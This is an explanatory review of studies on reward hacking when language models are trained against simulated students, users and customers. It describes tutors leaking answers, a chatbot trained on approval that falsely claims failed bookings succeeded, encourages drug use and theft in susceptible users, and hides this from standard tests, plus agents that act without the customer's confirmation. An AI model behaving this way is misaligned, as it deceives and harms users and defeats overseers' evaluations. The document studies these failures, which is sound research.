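The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the simulated student was a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues chose problems with a single numerical answer that the student could sometimes solve alone, on average 25% of the time. They used 10,000 problems for training and kept 500 for testing. About half the conversations began with the student's attempt at a solution, and the rest began with the tutor. In the prompts, the researchers told the tutor never to reveal the answer, and they told the student to expect a test at the end and advised it to cooperate with the teacher.

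After the conversation, which could last up to 16 turns, the student wrote eight complete solutions with the whole conversation still in view. A larger Qwen model then judged the tutor four times. Two of the judgments were about whether the tutor had given away the solution, and two were about its style, such as whether it had let the student do most of the talking. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\lambda$$

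where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the eight solutions that were correct, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if all four judgments were favourable and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the penalty $\lambda$ before training. An accepted conversation earns $r_{\text{sol}}$ and a rejected one earns $r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda$. (The full reward also included small terms for formatting and length.)

Giving away the answer therefore increases the tutor's reward whenever it raises the share of correct solutions by more than $\lambda$, even if the judge detects it. With $\lambda = 0$, the judge does not affect the reward.

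### What the penalty changed

The table shows how many percentage points each tutor added to the student's solve rate on the test problems and how often it leaked the solution. Gemma3-27B, a model from a different family, judged the leaks, so the tutors had not trained against it.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
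| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty roughly tripled both figures. In its first message of one conversation, the tutor trained this way worked through every case of a difficult equation and stated the final answer. Compared with the untrained tutor, the one trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ helped the student more than twice as much and leaked the answer about a third as often. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on leaks that the judge could recognise.

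Leakage doesn't fall steadily as the penalty grows. It rises from 10.6% to 18.4% between $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\lambda = 1.0$, and the sampling error from using 500 test problems is too small to explain the difference. However, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report only one result per setting, and repeating the training with the same settings can give a different result.

The leaks at high penalties are also odd because, once $\lambda$ reaches 1, a leak that the training judge caught could not have increased the reward. A rejected conversation then earns at most zero, which is no more than an accepted conversation earns if the student gets everything wrong afterward. The remaining leaks must be ones that this judge missed, or a behavior that about 300 training updates were too few to remove.

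A judge can miss both that a tutor gave away an answer and that the answer was wrong, as shown by a conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good teaching. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student is asked what the answer should have been. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer is 6,561. The tutor trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ gave the student the wrong answer, 81, while saying that it was not giving the answer away, and then praised the student for saying 81.

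*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, retested a tutor from the 2025 project with a newer judge. This time the tutor leaked in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it started from. The newer judge may have been stricter. The rules Macina and colleagues wrote for training their own tutors also count it as a leak if the tutor names the key method before the student has tried anything.

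### Reward error or simulator error

If a schoolchild replaced the simulated student and everything else stayed the same, the child could copy the full solution from the page during the test. The tutor's gain would remain, so by the definition that separates simulator exploitation from reward hacking, the fault lies in the reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues anticipated that the tutor would give away many answers with $\lambda = 0$.

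A teacher would instead test the child later, without the notes, and a child who had only copied would probably do badly. This test would not work on the simulated student, because it remembers nothing once the text of the conversation is removed and would solve exactly as many problems as before. The researchers had to leave some text in view to measure any improvement, so the simulator's limits helped produce the faulty reward.

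The error one sees depends on what $J_{\text{human}}$ measures. The transfer gap is probably small if it measures the child's score with the notes open, but could be very large if it measures the score a week later. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had neither score, and they list the lack of real students and of a delayed test among their study's limitations.

Few studies of tutoring with language models measure whether people learn. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 of these studies in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that ten measured learning in people. Only one of those ten tested whether the learning carried over to new material or lasted. They also point to research with delayed tests in which immediate success and lasting learning did not go together.

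Reward error is the better description for the tutor trained with $\lambda = 0$, because any student, simulated or human, could pass this test by copying the tutor's answer. If so, a better test should remove the problem, and Macina and colleagues tried one.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In their version, the student's test problem needs the same method as the one it discussed with the tutor, but has different numbers or a different story. For example, a student that got help adding up the prime factors of 85,085 then has to do the same for 34,034. The student can still see its own messages from the conversation, but a placeholder replaces each of the tutor's. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. If a student solved the new problem 20% of the time before the conversation and 60% after it, the reward would be $(0.6-0.2)/(1-0.2)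 = 0.5$.

A judge also checks that the tutor made no mathematical errors and did not hand over the solution. If the tutor fails either check, the reward is −0.2 however well the student did.

Macina and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter tutors with and without these conditions. The tutor trained with them gave away the solution in 31% of test conversations, and its student's average gain was 0.25. The tutor trained without them did so in 61%, and the average gain was 0.23. With the conditions, giving away the answer no longer increased the tutor's reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training didn't discourage it.

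Hiding the tutor's messages also left a loophole. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the solution appeared in the student's messages, which stayed visible. Others sent messages with almost no content and were rewarded for progress the student made by itself. The final instructions require the judge to reject both kinds of conversation.

These results are harder to blame on the reward alone. The test used a new problem and hid everything the tutor had said, yet the simulated student did about as well after copying a solution as after working one out. Macina and colleagues cite research finding that people retain much less of what they only read than of what they produce themselves. If that applies here, the simulated student has a quirk that a tutor could exploit even under a sensible reward. The evidence is thin, because the comparison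 rests on one training run per version and included no human students, who may also learn something from copying out a worked solution.

The reward clearly did cause one shortcoming. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, stopped asking students to work independently. The benefits of such practice appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one.

### Trying the tutor on other simulated students

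The cross-simulator test used for booking systems also works for tutors. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter tutor on a more elaborate simulated student. This student has a record of which pieces of knowledge it has mastered and a profile of five traits, such as perseverance and attention. At each turn, the program first chooses a behaviour, such as asking for help or going off task, and then writes a matching reply. A judge reads the conversation, in place of a final test, and scores the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, adapting to the student and not leaking the answer.

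Chang and colleagues then tried the tutor with two simulated students from other projects. The scores are averages on a 100-point scale.

| Simulated student | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| From MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| From SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

The average gain with the two unfamiliar students was 13.0 points, almost the same as with the familiar one, so the tutor doesn't seem to have specialised in the student it trained with. But the same judge apparently supplied both the reward and these scores, so testing with new students would not reveal whether the tutor had learned to exploit the judge's scoring.

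An outside judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, also scored the tutor higher after training. Its average score rose from 69.1 to 84.2, and its score for not leaking the answer rose from 41.1 to 76.5. Experienced teachers who read pairs of conversations without knowing which tutor was which preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one 66% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, to the trained tutor and presumably to the untrained one as well. These comparisons rate how the tutor taught and don't measure what pupils learned.

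In an earlier version of the tutor, reward training lengthened conversations from an average of 6.8 rounds to 16.7 while scores for guidance rose. A real pupil might have lost patience well before the end. Chang and colleagues added a penalty for length, which brought the average down to 6.9 rounds without lowering the overall score.

### A simulated student trained on real records

Another approach is to make the simulated student more realistic. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on the records of individual learners of chess, English writing and mathematics, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted with each learner's profile. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51.5% of the time, against 23.2% for GPT-5.4. After reading advice about a mistake, the simulators switched to the best move 90.7% of the time, against 71.9% for GPT-5.4.

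The second result doesn't show that the simulators are more realistic. The chess records contain no coaching, so Yang and colleagues had language models write the advice, and in every such training example the correct response was the best move according to a chess program. The players never saw this advice, so there is no record of how they would have responded. Real players sometimes miss a hint, and a simulator that learned only from successful corrections may be too easy to teach.

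Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor is given a position and a mistake that a real player made there, and writes advice. The simulated player then chooses a new move, and the tutor's reward depends on how much better that move is than the original. As in the maths experiment, the surest way to earn this reward is to give the answer. Their simulators found the best move 99.6% of the time after advice that explained the mistake and gave the correction, but 76.5% of the time after guiding questions. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 96.5% and 51.7%, so a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 would gain even more from giving the answer.

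Eight competitive chess players rated advice from three tutors without knowing which tutor gave it. All three tutors started from the same model, and two were then trained using rewards with different simulated players. The eight chess players provided 74 sets of ratings over 30 positions. Accuracy is the share of responses without a seriously misleading error, and the other two columns are ratings from 1 to 5.

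| Tutor | Accuracy | Quality of guidance | Fit to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues credit their trained simulator for the differences, but the two rewards differed in more than the simulated player. Only the StudentSim reward included two further factors, which reduced it when the advice misdescribed the board or didn't use guiding questions. The second factor served the same purpose as $\lambda$ did for the maths tutor, because advice with no sign of the preferred style kept only about 14% of its reward. These factors closely match two of the three ratings, since the first targets factual errors and the second targets the style preferred by the student raters had in mind when judging fit.

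The researchers argue that the factors are a benefit of their simulator, because they are calculated from its internal activity and GPT-5.4's is not accessible. But both factors depend only on the tutor's advice, so the same calculation could also have adjusted the GPT-5.4 reward. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the more realistic student. The two reward-trained tutors differed by only 0.23 points in quality of guidance, which neither factor directly targets.

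## Assistants that deceive and flatter simulated users for approval

The maths tutors earned their reward through a simulated student's test answers, but an assistant can earn it more directly by pleasing the simulated user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, and to encourage users to gamble, steal and take drugs. When only a few users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and behave well with everyone else.

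### From ratings to training examples

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. In most settings, a fixed copy of the same model played the user. It read the conversation and predicted how the user would rate the latest reply from 1 to 10. The reward for a reply was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability $p(k)$ that the simulator gave to each one:

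$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

If the simulator gives a 60% chance to a rating of 8 and a 40% chance to a rating of 3, the reward is 6.

In each round, Williams and colleagues used these scores to label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which made its replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. KTO doesn't require two answers to the same message, so it suits the ratings that real chatbot users leave. The updated policy then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the average rating stopped rising.

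Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice, so the policy had to learn behavior that worked on new users.

### What the policy learned in four settings

Williams and colleagues used prompts to set what the simulated user wanted and could see.

| Setting | What shaped the simulated rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
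| Booking | The user dislikes errors and cannot see whether the booking tool worked | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
| Advice on trying something risky | A user who takes the risk has a good experience | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | The user prefers answers that match their ideology | To agree, however extreme the view |

In the booking setting, the tool always failed. The policy was instructed not to give ticket details without a successful search, and was also told that the user would not know about an error unless the policy mentioned it. Admitting the error usually brought a low rating. After training, the policy often reported a successful booking instead. At other times it questioned the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone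 wrong.

In the therapy-style setting, the policy read notes about the user and then a message about a problem such as drinking, overspending or violence. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of selling medication taken from work. The trained policy called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

In the advice setting, simulated users were unsure about trying something risky for the first time, such as smoking. GPT-4o-mini played these users because Llama was not realistic enough. Another prompt was used to estimate how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the assistant's reply. Users who went ahead reported a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the policy earned higher ratings by making the risky activity sound attractive.

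Williams and colleagues plot how often each behaviour occurred but don't give most of the exact rates. Before training, the policy behaved well almost everywhere, except that it misbehaved in some advice conversations and strongly tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, up to 27 billion parameters, and sometimes carried over to new settings. For example, a policy trained only to give advice made false claims about bookings.

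### Targeting a small group of users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, described in their notes as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, wanted it to affirm a harmful wish. The others, described as independent, wanted it to talk them out of the wish.

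Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which has the same title as the paper, reports almost no difference in how badly the policy treated susceptible users as their share of the population changed. The researchers argue that the number of such users in the training data matters more than their share.

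Keeping only the extreme ratings may also give rare users more influence on the training. When 2% of users are susceptible, about three of every 160 conversations involve one. If all three rank among the top ten, they supply 30% of the thumbs-up examples.

The researchers gave a version of the policy trained with 10% susceptible users two copies of the same restaurant owner, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to stay awake at work. The copies differed only in two lines of the notes. When those lines described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the policy told him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine the effect of his addiction on his family, it suggested exercise or meditation.

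A simple calculation shows why the notes mattered. Suppose encouragement gains $g$ rating points with a susceptible user and loses $c$ points with anyone else. If $p$ is the probability that the current user is susceptible, encouragement raises the expected rating only when

$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

If $g$ and $c$ are equal, $p$ must exceed one half. When 2% of users are susceptible, a clue raises $p$ above one half only if it is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes could provide such a clue, because the researchers had them written to distinguish the two groups.

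In another experiment, the notes revealed only whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue, and only users who liked red rewarded encouragement. The policy learned this distinction faster than the one between gullible and independent users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In a further experiment, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

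Half of the users in these later experiments were susceptible. Williams and colleagues didn't test a population in which susceptible users were both rare and hard to recognise, though a real chatbot's users are probably closer to that.

### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. These came from two public collections of good and bad replies and made up to 75% of the training data. The examples reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect in the therapy-style one.

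They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere, and the policy still learned to behave badly.

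In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted to fly to Bali and had mentioned worrying about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the policy planned to recommend other dates or destinations where the user would meet fewer monkeys. The filter often let such steering through, even though its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

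The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy-style and political settings. It caught most of the harmful conversations, and nearly all of them in the therapy-style setting by the end of training, but the policy still learned from the conversations that passed. Suppose the filter allows only replies with a harm score of 1 or 2 out of 5. If simulated users rate the 2s higher than the 1s, training makes the policy more encouraging, and it starts to produce 3s and 4s. The filter removes these, but among the replies it allows, the more harmful ones still get higher ratings. A developer would therefore have to correct this pattern in the ratings as well as remove the worst conversations.

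### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested the trained policies on two public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test consists of 1,070 factual questions, posed with and without a hint about which answer the user believes. The second measures whether the model's comments on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times.

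Scores rose a little for the policies trained on political questions and on therapy-style chat with only susceptible users. The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. The tests contained no notes about a dependent user, so nothing in them would trigger the behavior it showed with such users. The policy trained to give risky advice even scored better than before on the sycophancy tests.

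Adding safety data made the results more misleading. The therapy-style policy then scored better on the tests while still encouraging harmful behaviour. A reader of the blog post suggested running the tests again with susceptible users' notes in the prompt. The researchers expected that this would reveal much more sycophancy, but it requires knowing which clue to include. (Inspecting conversations like those used in training can also reveal the problem, provided the bad behaviour is obvious enough.)

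The policy's written reasoning was no more reliable. Williams and colleagues prompted a trained version to explain its motives in a private scratchpad before answering, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes included a warning from thousands of doctors that methamphetamine would kill the user, but the policy advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Training had not used a scratchpad, so it had never directly rewarded these justifications.

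### A quirk written into the prompt

A critic could object that the researchers built the result into the experiment. They instructed the therapy simulator to seek approval for harmful plans and the political simulator to prefer agreement. The booking prompt included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors", and the booking tool never worked. In the advice setting, taking a risk reliably led to a good experience. Training against such users could hardly have rewarded honesty, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary simulator would have these quirks, or how often real people would respond the same way.

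Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the design are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. They add that a small minority of susceptible users is enough for it to emerge. They expect some people to reward flattery, or to judge a reply before its consequences appear. Users may also fail to see what a chatbot has done, or give misleading ratings on purpose. The researchers did not train on ratings from real people, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They point instead to a study by Wen and others, in which training on approval made a model better at convincing real evaluators of wrong answers.

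Under this reply, the practical warning still holds, but the experiment is an example of something different. If real people would also give the harmful answers a thumbs-up, the fault lies in using immediate approval as the reward. This seems to fit the booking setting better, since a person who can't see the failed tool call would probably be pleased too, at least until they arrived at the hotel. The therapy-style result would be simulator exploitation if few real users wanted encouragement, though for those who did, the fault would still lie in the reward. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives some reason to expect a transfer gap, since its simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while its human users were less sycophantic than the models.

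A replication qualifies the claim that the simulators left the policy no good alternative. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were susceptible. The training algorithm compared five replies to the same message, whereas the original method picked the extremes from many different conversations. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others.

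Larger models showed a smaller difference in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but a larger difference in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). Some of the larger models earned high ratings in the therapy setting without encouraging harm. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking the user questions raised ratings in the therapy setting, while warnings and refusals lowered them. They conclude that the reward allowed harmful behaviour but did not require it.

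Safety training seems to explain much of the protection. In the therapy setting, two models with 7 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, while chatbots of the same size showed little or no harm. The prompt's description of the task also mattered. In the advice setting, larger models tended to behave worse, but telling the models they were therapists removed this tendency. The full therapy pattern appeared only after the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. The larger models responded more safely to an explicit warning but were also better at spotting and using a subtle sign that someone wanted approval.

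The replication still relied on simulated users that were told what to like, and the ratings depended heavily on which model played them. Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 3,300 of the same replies. Its rating was within one point of the original simulator's only 12% of the time, although the two models ranked the replies in a moderately similar order.

### Ratings from real users

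The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

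The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the public tests in the simulated study. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

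The episode supports Williams and colleagues' claim that real ratings can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may account for only part of the shift. Its account also doesn't show that the model singled out susceptible people. OpenAI had seen some cases in which the memory feature, which stores information about a user, worsened sycophancy, but it had no evidence that the feature did so generally. The episode is also an example of a faulty reward, since the approval came from people.

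*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, provides evidence on which conversations people approve of. The researchers used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for those that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

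In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the claim that some people reward answers that may harm them, but users may have liked something other than the risky part, such as how well a message was written. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

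One in 300 is well below the 2% that Williams and colleagues tested. But a popular chatbot has a very large number of conversations, and at that rate a million of them would include about 3,300 with a severely vulnerable user. That may be enough for the policy to learn from if it can recognise such users and they reward harmful answers, which they won't necessarily do.

Sharma and colleagues also found cases where approval came too early to be a good measure. In about 50 instances, people sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and some felt the words were not their own.

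## Tool-using agents that overfit one language model playing the customer

An experiment in *LOGIGEN*, a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, suggests that a customer-service agent can come to depend on the particular language model that played the customer in training, even when that model does not score it. The agent talks to the simulated customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and earns reward only if the database ends up correct. This seems to prevent it from earning reward with a false statement, as an assistant trained on a simulated user's approval ratings can.

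### A reward that checks the database

Many of these agents are trained or tested on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, or on its successor, τ²-bench. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the original as having 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation. The simulated customer receives written instructions about its goal, and the agent receives the company's rules and the tools. The agent succeeds if its messages contain the information the customer needed and the final database is identical to the single correct outcome. A program checks both conditions, so no language model has to judge the conversation.

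The Baidu researchers generated more than 20,000 training tasks of this kind. They measure the distance between two states of a database, $s_a$ and $s_b$, by counting the rows that appear in only one of them:

$$D(s_a,s_b)=\sum_{T}\bigl|\text{rows}(T,s_a)\,\triangle\,\text{rows}(T,s_b)\bigr|$$

Here $T$ runs over the tables, and $\triangle$ gives the rows that appear in only one of a table's two versions. The count ignores timestamps and automatically generated ID numbers. The agent succeeds only if the distance between the final state and the target is zero.

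Suppose a customer wants to cancel one order and correct the address on another. Two rows have to change, and each counts twice, once in its old form and once in its new form, so the distance starts at 4. Cancelling the right order reduces it to 2. If the agent then cancels a third order by mistake, the distance goes back up to 4. During training, a step that increases the distance or breaks a rule built into the database counts against the agent, even if the conversation succeeds.

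### How an easy customer raises an exact score

This reward depends on the final state of the database, not on how much help the agent got from the simulated customer, whose prompt contains the whole task.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp for one of several similar models. The agent picks the right one 90% of the time if it has a full description and 50% of the time if it doesn't. When the agent asks for "every detail of your request", the simulated customer recites its instructions 90% of the time, but only 20% of people would give that much detail. The agent then succeeds in $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.5=86\%$ of conversations with the simulator and 58% of conversations with people. If asking a few short questions would succeed 75% of the time with either, training with the simulator would favour the request for every detail, even though the short questions work better with people.

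Each reward in this example is correct because the agent chose the right lamp. The simulated success rate is misleading only because people would supply the description less often than the simulated customer does.

Zhou and colleagues found that language models playing the customer tend to give complete information early and show little real uncertainty. When the agent makes a mistake, they tend to change course without objecting, whereas people push back. On a 100-point index of how closely simulated customers resemble people, the best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for groups of people measured against one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an earlier version of the model that plays the customer in the Baidu experiment.

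*MIMESIS* reports a larger difference in success rates. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, three leading commercial models playing the customer produced success rates of 82.4% to 84.4%, compared with 63.6% for people, a figure Zhou and colleagues also reported. That figure may come from their recordings. If their agent was a different model, part of the difference would come from the agent rather than the customer. Two small Qwen models with no special training as customers were harder customers than people, with success rates about 15 points lower.

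### Training at two temperatures

The Baidu researchers tested for dependence on the simulator by changing how predictable the customer was. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $z_i$ and then drawing one at random. The temperature $T$ determines how strongly the draw favours high scores:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1.0, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. Lower temperatures make likely tokens more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at 1.0, the first has a probability of about 98% at 0.1. A reply with five such choices would take its most likely form about 8% of the time at 1.0 and 92% of the time at 0.1. A simulated customer at the lower temperature therefore gives nearly the same answer whenever the agent asks the same thing.

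Both agents started from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning on part of the training tasks, skipping the initial training on example conversations that the paper's main agents received. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, at temperature 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. During training, the researchers tested both agents on τ²-bench with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer.

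The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward in training than the one with the more varied customer, and its reward rose faster. In tests, its success rate stayed high throughout with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, but rose and then declined with GPT-4.1. In the retail tasks, its success rate with GPT-4.1 peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent with the more varied customer had steady or improving results with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

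The researchers call this "user-simulator hacking". They say the first agent learned to phrase its messages in ways that reliably drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2 at low temperature. The phrasing stopped working with GPT-4.1 because it replied differently.

### How much the curves establish

The drop in the agent's success rate with GPT-4.1 as the customer is good evidence that the agent came to depend on its training customer. If long training had damaged its ability to use the tools or follow the rules, its success rate should have fallen with both customers. A difficult test customer can't explain the drop either, since the agent had done better with GPT-4.1 a few hundred training steps earlier.

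The higher training reward at temperature 0.1 is weaker evidence of exploitation. A customer at temperature 1.0 probably makes more mistakes, such as giving a wrong detail or ending the conversation early, and some of these would make the task impossible. A consistent customer also makes it easier to work out which of the agent's moves led to success. Both effects would raise the reward at 0.1 without any exploitation.

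The evidence that variety prevents the decline is also inconclusive. The agent trained with the varied customer learned more slowly, so training may have stopped before it reached the same decline. The comparison appears to rest on one training run per temperature.

The researchers print no conversation in which the agent extracts a hint, and they don't count hints. Their curves would look much the same if the agent had gained no unearned reward but had got used to DeepSeek's way of writing and lost the ability to deal with other customers. Comparing how much the customer reveals to early and late versions of the agent would help to distinguish hint extraction from this narrowing of skill.

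*Not Every User Says It All* shows that an agent's training can affect how much a simulated customer says. In that study, a program hid sentences from the customer's replies before the agent read them. When replies later arrived intact, an agent trained with about 40% of the sentences hidden drew 28.7 sentences per conversation from the customer, while an agent trained on complete replies drew 19.1 in about as many turns. The first agent had a good reason to seek fuller answers, but an agent could learn to draw hints from a simulated customer in the same way.

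GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so it may share some of DeepSeek's generosity. An agent could then exploit both models, and the test wouldn't detect it. GPT-4.1 may also have habits that few customers share, so the size of the fall doesn't indicate how the agent would do with people.

The experiment also bears on the paper's main result. The best Baidu agent succeeded in 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in this test and in training, where its temperature was 1.0. Several competing agents in the same table had GPT-4.1 as their customer, so the comparison may favour the Baidu agent. Much of its gain is probably real, because preliminary training on examples had already raised its success rate to 62.7%, and the varied customer caused no visible decline in the smaller experiment.

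*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes an airline agent trained with DeepSeek-V3 as the customer and tested with GPT-4.1. The paper lists this change as a limitation. The change makes the test score harder to compare with the training results, but it also means that the agent couldn't have raised that score with tricks that work only on DeepSeek-V3.

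### When specialisation appears early and disappears

A smaller experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* showed a different pattern over time. The researchers trained one retail agent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. They then ran a cross-simulator test, a method developers of booking systems had used since 2005. The table gives success rates on 34 tasks, each run three times. An epoch is one pass through the training tasks.

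| Training customer | Epochs | Tested with 20b | Tested with 120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| 20b | 4 | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| 120b | 4 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| 20b | 8 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| 120b | 8 | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four epochs, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained with. The specialisation, calculated as for the booking systems, was 12.7 points. After eight epochs it was −3.0, so the advantage had gone.

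This doesn't contradict the Baidu result. The experiment lasted 40 training steps, whereas the Baidu agent's retail score began to fall only after 600. The models playing the two customers also come from the same family and may share many quirks. With so few tasks and one training run per customer, chance could explain both the early specialisation and its disappearance. The researchers draw no conclusion about which customer is better to train with.

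### Steps that leave no trace in the database

An exact check of the database also misses some of what the agent should do. In a travel-booking example from *LOGIGEN*, the company's rules require the agent to summarise each change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The customer's answer doesn't appear in the database, so the agent earns the same reward whether or not it waits for one.

*Not Every User Says It All* gives evidence that training can teach an agent to ignore the customer's answer. The researchers looked at retail conversations in which their program had hidden the customer's "yes" from the agent. The untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead anyway 18% of the time. After training with a simulated customer whose replies always arrived intact, the agent went ahead 78% of the time.

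A simulated customer with a fixed goal probably agrees to nearly every correct proposal, so waiting for its answer rarely changes the outcome. A person might notice a mistake in the summary or decide against the change. If people refuse more often than the simulator does, the agent has learned a habit that works only in simulation. The reward is also part of the problem, because it omits a rule the agent is supposed to follow. No people took part in the study, so it doesn't show how much the simulator and the reward each contributed.

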